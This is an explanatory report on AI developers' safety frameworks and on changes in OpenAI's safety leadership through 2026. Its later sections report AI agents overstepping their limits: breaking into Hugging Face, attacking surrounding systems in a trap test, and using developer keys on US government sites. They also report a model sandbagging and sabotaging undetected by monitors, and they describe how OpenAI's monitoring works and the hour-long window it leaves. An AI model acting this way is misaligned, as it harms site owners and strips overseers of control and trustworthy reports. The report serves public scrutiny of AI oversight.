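# Changes in safety leadership at AI developers and the revision of their safety policies

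## What is an AI safety framework, and whose job is it to enforce one?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will have in place before it releases a model that has them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write similar documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA,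 Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

Most of these documents deal with catastrophe and leave ordinary faults, such as wrong or offensive answers, to other policies. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments, a term Anthropic (2026) uses in a post explaining a rewrite of its policy. An if-then commitment requires the company to have certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The level of ability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold. Nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have conditions under which the company would hold back a release, and eight have conditions under which it would stop developing a model.

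Employees do nearly all of this work. They run the tests, interpret the results, choose the safeguards and approve the release, and their superiors can rewrite the framework. Whether changes in who holds these jobs are related to changes in the frameworks depends first on which powers each job carries.

### One model, from test to release

Suppose a developer that follows OpenAI's 2025 framework has nearly finished Heron, a model that is unusually good at biology.

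The evaluators first run automated tests on a version of Heron that almost never refuses a request, with the best available tools attached, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a preset score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. The evaluators send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

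The committee considers two biology thresholds. Heron reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with what that person could have done with 2021 tools. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. If Heron scores slightly above the cutoff on several tests, the committee can declare the High threshold crossed or order a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies or a team of specialists trying to extract dangerous help from the model.

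Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes more judgment than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A framework therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since superseded, required the company to treat a model as over the threshold whenever it could not show that the model was safely under it. OpenAI did something similar with a model named Astra in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. After more testing, it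 confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

Back to Heron, which the committee now places at High. The developer may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways in which the harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. For Heron the protections might include training it to refuse, monitoring for suspicious use and checking the identity of anyone who wants its full biology skills. The developer must also secure the model's weights, the file of numbers that would let a thief run Heron without any of these protections. (At Critical, safeguards would have to be in place during development as well, and the developer would have to halt further development until it had worked out what they should be.)

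The committee can then recommend release, ask for better evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose additional ones or a narrower release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, considers the recommendation, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

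Every step after the first depends on someone having judged the model's abilities correctly. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported his explanation and the company's decision to rewrite its framework.

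### Who can advise, decide and overrule

OpenAI and Anthropic divide the powers differently. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advise on risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and reviewers, usually with outside comment |
| Decide | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
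| Veto or reverse | Board can reverse a decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one situation |
| Propose amendments | No named role | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approve amendments | Chief executive or a delegate, after the group's recommendation | Board, in consultation with the Trust |

OpenAI's committee has only an advisory role. The chief executive, or a delegate, receives its advice, appoints its members and chair, and can act without the committee. OpenAI wrote into the framework that the committee cannot "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive or delegate, and it has to choose to step in.

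Anthropic gives much more responsibility to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The RSO proposes changes to the policy, oversees its implementation and resources, and settles questions of interpretation. The RSO also approves relevant development and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives reports of violations. The RSO and the chief executive both approve the Risk Report, an assessment that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and the plans that depend on it. The policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the two, so it is unclear whether the RSO could stop a release that the chief executive wanted.

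The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that elects part of the board, normally learn of these decisions afterwards. But they must approve a decision in advance when the case for going ahead rests heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

Other companies divide these responsibilities differently. In the excerpts that METR collected, Cohere's chief executive delegates final authority over safety to the chief scientist, Naver gives it to the board or the board's risk committee, and Microsoft gives it to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates.

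The companies can also amend the documents themselves. None of the amendment rules quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* requires an outsider's consent, although Magic's board must hear from outside advisers before it raises a threshold. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. California and the European Union have begun to set legal requirements for frameworks. OpenAI (2026) addresses these requirements in a separate document and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own practices.

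The company that writes a safety framework is also mostly responsible for enforcing it. Staff at both companies can report suspected violations. Anthropic must have a way for complaints about the RSO to reach a board member. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

### What a company loses when safety staff change

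Suppose that Heron's developer loses the chair of its safety committee. The damage depends a good deal on how.

If the chair resigns, the company can lose the chair's knowledge of which test results the committee distrusted and which thresholds were compromises, little of which reaches a published framework. But someone who resigns can usually choose when to leave, and can spend the last weeks writing things down or briefing a successor. The formal authority stays with the post, as long as somebody fills it. Anthropic has promised to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), so it should always have an officer, though not necessarily an experienced one.

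A dismissal can remove the same knowledge without any handover. It can also affect the independence of the people who stay, because an adviser who sees a colleague lose a job after raising an objection has a reason to object less, whatever the true grounds for the dismissal. OpenAI's leadership also has a less visible way to influence advisers, since members of the advisory group serve one-year terms and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. OpenAI presents this as a way to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. It may well work that way, but the members still depend on the person they advise for their seats.

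When a company reassigns a safety role internally, the previous holder's knowledge stays at the company, at least for a time. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* records that in October 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Both men were co-founders, and Kaplan could presumably ask McCandlish why an earlier decision was made. Kaplan also had another executive job, which raises the question of how many hours a week someone with a full-time post can give to a safety role.

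A company can also merge or dissolve a safety team without anyone leaving. Heron's evaluators might join the group that builds the product. Their testing would then compete with other work for their time, and they might report to a manager whose launch date depends on the results. Heron would probably lose their knowledge more slowly than if they had left, as they moved to other projects and nobody was responsible for preserving it.

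Outsiders have trouble establishing that such a change has happened. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first described the team as split up, but an update to the article noted that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### When is a commitment weaker?

A revision weakens a commitment if the new wording requires less, covers fewer cases or is easier to waive. Here is an invented clause to try this on:

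> Before releasing any model that crosses the biology threshold, the company will have an outside laboratory attack its safeguards for thirty days. Only the board may grant an exception.

If the company changes thirty days to ten, the clause requires less. If it changes "any model" to "any new model", the clause covers less, because an upgraded Heron could skip the test. If it lets the chief executive grant exceptions, the test is just as strict but easier to avoid.

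A revision that replaces "for thirty days" with "until the laboratory is confident in them" is harder to judge. A careful laboratory might now take sixty days, but another might take only three without the company breaking any promise. By the three tests, the revision counts as weaker because it removes the guaranteed minimum, even if the testing gets better in practice.

"Weaker" here describes a policy's wording, and a company can have good reasons to weaken it. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its regular evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The new rule requires less frequent evaluations but may also have produced better ones, which we can't determine from the wording alone.

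Waivers deserve a close look because they often appear far from the promises they qualify. In a separate section on marginal risk, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. If a later version dropped the announcement requirement, the company could lower its safeguards with less scrutiny, even though the text describing those safeguards had not changed.

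The tests have to be applied to each provision separately, because one revision can loosen some promises and tighten others. Anthropic's July 2026 update did both in small ways. The company previously had to give all staff with regular clearance a fully unredacted Risk Report. It now has to give that version to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance get one with minimal redactions. The update also requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from the public version, which it did in its previous report without having promised to.

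Whether a bigger revision improves a framework overall is a matter of opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and introduced the Risk Reports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund describe their first reaction as "rather negative" and their later view as more positive, largely because of the added transparency. An outside review of OpenAI's 2025 revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is also mixed. The reviewer thought the new version was much better on the risk of misaligned models inside the company, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. But the safeguards sections generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, so the reviewer did not consider the framework "much of a commitment".

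## Who ran safety at OpenAI before its framework was rewritten in April 2025?

No one person ran safety at OpenAI. The company had three safety teams when it published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, The Decoder reported at the time. Safety Systems handled models already in use, Preparedness tested the most advanced models for catastrophic risks, and Superalignment studied how to control future AI far more capable than people. By 15 April 2025, when OpenAI replaced the framework, it had disbanded Superalignment, and two successive heads of Preparedness had moved to other jobs.

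### From three teams to a committee

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under co-founder Ilya Sutskever and longtime safety researcher Jan Leike. It gave them less than four years to work out how to make superintelligent systems safe and promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this computing power and instead got a far smaller share of the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. One of them said nobody had defined whether the 20% meant 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth, so the team had no agreed figure to hold the company to.

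Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Six months earlier, Sutskever had voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman.

The Preparedness team was more closely connected to the framework. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a Senate forum on 6 December that the team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk, and the framework came out twelve days later. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the team ran the tests, kept a public Scorecard of risk levels, forecast when dangerous abilities would arrive, and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory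 Group, the company's leadership and the board. It was also supposed to maintain the framework. Any team that wanted to change a provision had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it.

OpenAI also named Superalignment in that document as one of the teams that Preparedness should consult about safeguards. The reference stayed for eleven months after the team ceased to exist. Evidently nobody was keeping the text current, though this may have done no harm, since the company still had other alignment researchers to ask.

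In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning. Altman said Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work" (Kaur and Biswas, Reuters). Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher, would manage much of the team's work. OpenAI told staff that Mądry's new role was bigger, but someone who had seen the announcement told The Information that the role looked much less prominent than his old one.

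Three more senior people left the company that year:

- John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic in August.
- Miles Brundage resigned in October. He had advised executives and the board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.
- Weng left in November, four months after she had taken on Preparedness with Candela.

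Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, was disbanded when he left. In his message to staff, which The Obsolete Newsletter reprinted, he said that its economists would report to OpenAI's new chief economist and that the other members would move to various teams. He was also helping to transfer some projects to a new group called Mission Alignment. Publicly, he wrote that no leading AI company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI.

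Candela announced on LinkedIn on 14 April 2025 that he had stepped down too. Three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team, and was writing code again for the first time in eleven years. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* appeared the next day. OpenAI published the second framework around noon that day, shortly after Obsolete asked it for comment. The request might have affected the hour of publication, but the framework is 21 pages long, so the request is unlikely to have changed its contents.

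A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the company had consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal had been leading that group for two months, and Johannes Heidecke led Safety Systems. Apparently nobody had succeeded Candela, and the second framework does not mention a Preparedness team.

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in the December 2023 framework, though Obsolete also wrongly reported that the second framework introduced it. The group already had a chair, yearly rotation of members and the rule, kept in 2025, that it could not "filibuster" a decision by leadership. In OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), dated 7 February, it appears as an established body. The April 2025 framework gave the group more work but no power over the chief executive. In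 2023 the group judged the cases that Preparedness and other teams sent up to it. Under the 2025 framework it also approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might happen, settles doubts about which models the framework covers, and oversees the framework as a whole.

### The two texts compared

The table lists five provisions that OpenAI changed and shows how each fares on the three tests for a weakened commitment: whether it requires less, covers fewer cases or is easier to waive.

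| Provision | December 2023 | April 2025 | Weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical only, with new definitions | In some areas |
| Release | Allowed if risk after safeguards is "medium" or below | Allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Yes, in wording |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Not tracked | Yes |
| Fine-tuned versions | Tested for each kind of misuse | Mentioned only as an example | Yes |
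| Risky release by a rival | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions | Yes |

OpenAI explained in the 2025 change log that it was dropping the "low" and "medium" risk levels because neither had played a part in its operations. That is nearly true, since neither level triggered any safeguards, but "medium" was the highest level at which a model could be released. Outsiders could no longer see when a model moved from low to medium, which had been a warning sign, but no protection depended on it.

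The new definitions of the two remaining levels matter more. OpenAI made the Critical level for hacking easier to reach. In 2023, one way for a model to qualify was to find and exploit flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. Now it only has to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". This makes the commitment stronger, because a less capable model can trigger the strictest rules.

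Two changes in OpenAI's 2025 framework mean that fewer models would count as Critical. In 2023, a model was Critical if it could do AI research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. By 2025, it had to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or to have produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. The 2023 Critical level also covered a model that could survive and copy itself in the outside world. OpenAI moved this ability to a new list of "Research Categories", which it studies but for which it has set no High or Critical thresholds.

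The change for biology is harder to judge. A model that enabled anyone to make a known biological weapon would have been rated Critical in 2023, but would be rated only High under the 2025 definitions. However, OpenAI now measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline will not rise as ordinary chatbots improve.

OpenAI's first framework ruled out releasing any model that still had more than a "medium risk" after safeguards. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above that level, which was true only of the risk after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model with high-risk abilities once it had lowered the model's score, and limiting access to trusted users might have been enough to lower it. Both versions of the framework allow OpenAI to release a dangerous model with safeguards in place.

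The 2023 framework required evaluators to repeat their tests on the model with its safeguards in place and get a result of medium or lower. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence for each safeguard and judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. The new wording requires less because it replaces a fixed ceiling with a judgment.

But the old test was poor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a protected model will usually refuse a direct dangerous request, which shows little about whether its safeguards would stop an attacker who keeps looking for a way around the refusal. A model with weak safeguards could have passed. OpenAI called the method "flawed" in the change log. The new approach is probably a better test of safeguards, though it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

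The rule for Critical models became slightly stricter. Previously, OpenAI could continue developing such a model once safeguards had reduced the risk to High, and the rule exempted work that improved safety. OpenAI now has to halt all development, including safety work, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The change to persuasion is the easiest of the five to judge, because OpenAI removed the whole risk category. In 2023, a model would have been rated "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI described that ability as a potential weapon for controlling nation-states and interfering with democracy. The framework's first worked example was about a model with "high" persuasive ability.

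OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post announcing the revision, said the company would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework itself adds that many of these problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not meet the definition of severe harm. But OpenAI did not explain why a weapon for controlling nation-states, as described in 2023, would not meet that definition. It may have come to consider that description far-fetched, or decided that the harm would be too gradual to meet its new requirement that harms be "instantaneous or irremediable".

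Experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that it was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told the magazine that it was reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service because it is so hard to test for before release. The reviewer who compared the two frameworks also thought the removal was right but was somewhat worried about models that deceive people.

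Fine-tuning is extra training that specializes a finished model. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no protections in place, because such training might bring out abilities that ordinary testing would miss. The 2025 framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what evaluators might do if OpenAI planned to release a model's weights. Evaluators still have to use a version that almost never refuses, but they no longer have to train it to be good at, say, designing a pathogen.

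Before the revision, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He praised OpenAI as the only company to have made this promise, but found little evidence in published reports that it was keeping it. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times similarly reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o that had solved one biological task, and gave no such result for any newer model.

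When the second framework came out, Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was "overall happy" to see an update, which had probably taken a lot of work and was not strictly required. The word "quietly" is fair for the change on fine-tuning, because OpenAI's change log entry on testing methods describes the revision as providing "more detail" and does not mention that OpenAI removed a promise. It would be less fair for the change on persuasion, which OpenAI listed and explained.

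The 2025 framework's clause on marginal risk allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards after a rival's risky release, which the 2023 framework did not. This makes the commitment easier to waive, though OpenAI must, among other things, stay more protective than the rival. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune that the clause pointed to a race to the bottom. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the clause. It does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, but considers a public promise to do so, backed by information, better than none.

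A less noticed passage may be the easier way to relax the rules. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough, it weighs four factors, including the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group could therefore lower the standard in an ordinary decision because a rival has released a dangerous model, and the passage does not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

### What OpenAI added, and what else it dropped

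The biggest addition concerns models that misbehave on their own. The first framework had one sentence about this, which applied to Critical models. The second requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model with High hacking ability on a large scale inside the company. It also covers major AI agents used only internally, whereas the 2023 release rule concerned only outside use. Safeguards Reports and a promise to investigate employees' reports of violations are also new.

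OpenAI also removed some procedures, which attracted less attention than the removal of persuasion. In 2023 it had promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results. It now arranges outside testing if it decides a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The same reviewer called the new wording "weaker but more honest", saying that OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. The company had also planned to hold emergency drills at least once a year, but in 2025 it gave them lower priority than continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

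The procedure for changing the framework also became looser. The Safety Advisory Group still reviews each proposal, but the proposer no longer has to write down the evidence on both sides. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but fewer employees may see them. Under the 2023 version, reports and decisions were to be visible within the company, with redactions where necessary, whereas under the 2025 version an employee could request a summary. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so compartmentalized that "I could never really tell what we had promised", which would make it hard to notice that a promise had been removed.

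### Did the text weaken because Candela left?

The head of Preparedness stepped down three weeks before OpenAI published a framework with several weaker commitments. The record mostly suggests that the company had not been waiting for this departure to make the changes.

OpenAI began drafting the revision while Candela was still in charge, so his departure cannot have prompted it. In its February update, about six weeks before he changed jobs, OpenAI said that it was "actively working on a revised version" with changes to the risk thresholds and safeguards. The update does not show which clauses had already been drafted, and it restates the old release rule as the one in force.

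He also seems to have helped write the new version. The spokesperson told Obsolete that he had worked closely on it, which is plausible because his team was responsible for maintaining the framework. But this is the company's account of an awkward departure, and it leaves open whether he proposed the weaker clauses, accepted them or argued against them.

Mądry's move fits a little better with the idea that OpenAI weakened its promises because its safety leaders changed. He led Preparedness when OpenAI published the stronger promises, and he had been out of the role for nine months when it withdrew them. The tests on fine-tuned models follow a similar pattern. GPT-4o is the model OpenAI is known to have fine-tuned for a biology test, and its safety report came out in August 2024, just after his move. The Financial Times found no such tests for o1, whose report followed in December. But OpenAI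 was also releasing models more often by then, and wrote in the second framework that it needed tests that could keep up. It would have had an obvious reason to skip slow, expensive fine-tuning whoever was in charge.

If Adler and the reviewer are right, OpenAI had stopped keeping at least two of its promises, on fine-tuning and on audits, before it deleted them, so those deletions made the framework match what the company was already doing.

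The reorganization may also have come before Candela's decision to step down. Agarwal had been running the Safety Advisory Group since about mid-February, a month or more before Candela stepped down, and the group was taking over the governance work. Candela's job may therefore have been disappearing, which would explain both his move and his team's absence from the new framework without either having caused the other. He stayed at the company, and the spokesperson expected that he would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity".

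## What happened to OpenAI's safety leadership and framework after April 2025?

By August 2026, OpenAI had lost both people who were running its main safety bodies when it published its safety framework in April 2025. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff in July that he was leaving, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the Safety Advisory Group, left the same month. On 7 August the company slowed work on a model called Astra under the framework's rules, and on 18 August it announced that it was rewriting those rules.

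### The reorganizations of 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI began searching for a new head of preparedness. The post had apparently been vacant since Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down that spring. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job in February 2026. The same month it disbanded Mission Alignment, a seven-person team to which Miles Brundage had been handing over projects when he left in 2024. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. He resigned in July, four days before Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reported that Heidecke was also leaving.

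Chief research officer Mark Chen announced a bigger change in July, in a memo seen by WIRED. All of OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Chen wrote that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which kept increasing the demands on safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was looking for a permanent head.

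WIRED reported that Heidecke left after the reorganization, so OpenAI probably did not merge the departments because he had left. He may have left because of the merger or for unrelated reasons.

The merger carries an obvious risk because the same executive is now responsible for both safety tests and the research projects they might delay, and nobody outside her department has to hear about a conflict between them. But Glaese had led alignment, so she was not new to safety work. Stan notes that OpenAI had also placed safety under a research lead once before, less than two years earlier.

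Other parts of the company also lost leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the exits of the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and the chief executive's top deputy within about a month, along with Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. One of its sources said the company was overdue in removing underperforming leaders before it went public. That remark may not have been about the safety staff. Still, when a company replaces executives in several departments at once, the exits from safety are weaker evidence of a dispute about safety.

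### Does OpenAI still have a Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August that this was untrue. The Next Web had based its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on the newspaper's account without asking OpenAI for comment, and acknowledged that it should have asked. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

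Both accounts say that senior researchers at OpenAI now each handle a different kind of danger and report to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety", without the word "interim". Scandinaro ran preparedness for about five months and now studies the possible consequences of self-improving AI. Neither account names a new head of preparedness, and they disagree about whether the researchers who do this work are still a team.

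OpenAI and the newspaper may mean different things by "team". The spokesperson listed leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, the three areas where the 2025 framework has thresholds. OpenAI can reasonably call those researchers a team if they still plan their tests together and assess each model jointly, but the newspaper's description is better if each group works inside a separate department. An organization chart would mostly show which is the case.

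The loss of a separate head probably matters more than the name. Preparedness was Scandinaro's whole job, but Jain runs it along with the rest of Safety Systems. When two subjects have different leaders, both could easily overlook a danger that spans the two. The Hugging Face breach involved this kind of danger. The AI agents needed hacking skill to get in, but they also went beyond their assigned task, a tendency that a test of hacking skill would not reveal.

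The Next Web also makes the case for dividing the work. A central team can accumulate warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who work alongside the engineers may notice problems sooner. That is plausible, and other companies organize their security staff this way, but the specialists may then report to the manager whose model they are assessing.

Disbanding the team would not have broken OpenAI's 2025 framework, which does not mention such a team. The change fits less well with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. That framework lists the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems among those who may propose changes to it. By August, no one was publicly known to be head of preparedness. The list also includes the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the company's executives, so OpenAI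 can still amend the document without a head of preparedness.

### How OpenAI slowed Astra

The table sets the changes in safety staff beside the decisions about models.

| Date in 2026 | Safety staff | Models and framework |
|---|---|---|
| February | Scandinaro arrives; Mission Alignment ends | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High for hacking |
| July | Safety joins research; Achiam, Heidecke and Agarwal leave or resign; Scandinaro's job ends | OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face breach |
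| 7 August | | OpenAI slows Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI denies that it disbanded Preparedness | OpenAI announces the rewrite |
| 1 September | | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 25 September | | OpenAI pauses training again |

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

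OpenAI had already applied the framework in June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology, and in February 2026, when it treated a model as High for hacking. But only the Critical level requires safeguards during development. Astra is the first model OpenAI has put at that level, so this was the first known time the framework interrupted a model's development.

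OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

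In the meantime, OpenAI had changed how it monitors its models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the post of 18 August, explains that monitoring had concentrated on frontier training runs and on models used inside the company, which OpenAI had considered the riskiest work. It did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. In the new system, detectors read the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, safety, security and research staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could therefore misbehave for about an hour before anyone stopped it. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing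 needed to run the models it monitors.

OpenAI set up a trap, based on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, at a time when the company was relying more on monitoring. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

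OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, with tighter limits on who could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI said parts of the development and release were delayed, but without a planned date to compare with, outsiders cannot tell how much delay the framework caused.

### How much did the framework constrain the company?

Some of OpenAI's restraint that summer was not prompted by a threshold. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, it cited both Astra and the Hugging Face breach. On 1 September, it wrote more specifically that it had paused certain frontier training after the breach to better isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring. The pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned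 reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The agents had found and used developer keys to collect data from the Department of Education, though the data all turned out to be public. The company did not cite a capability threshold as the reason for either the July or the September pause. Evidently, it will stop training after an alarming incident even if no threshold requires it.

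The Next Web had proposed in August that the real test of OpenAI's safety process would be whether the company announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it. OpenAI announced the September pause itself. But an outside evaluator, Transluce, reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

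The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the framework mattered. Astra had no part in the breach, and outsiders would not have known its test results, so OpenAI could have said nothing. Instead, it restricted the model while still unsure of the rating. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has done this before "out of an abundance of caution", but does not promise to do it again. The breach had surely made OpenAI's staff more nervous about hacking, but having a named threshold probably made it harder to carry on as planned.

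The episode also exposed a weak point in the 2025 framework, which required OpenAI to halt a Critical model's development while it worked out the safeguards. OpenAI never described a complete halt to Astra. It could argue that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, and that the safeguards were ready by then. On that reading, a company can avoid the halt by waiting to confirm the rating until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI did pause a significant amount of Astra work before confirming the rating, but it chose which work to pause.

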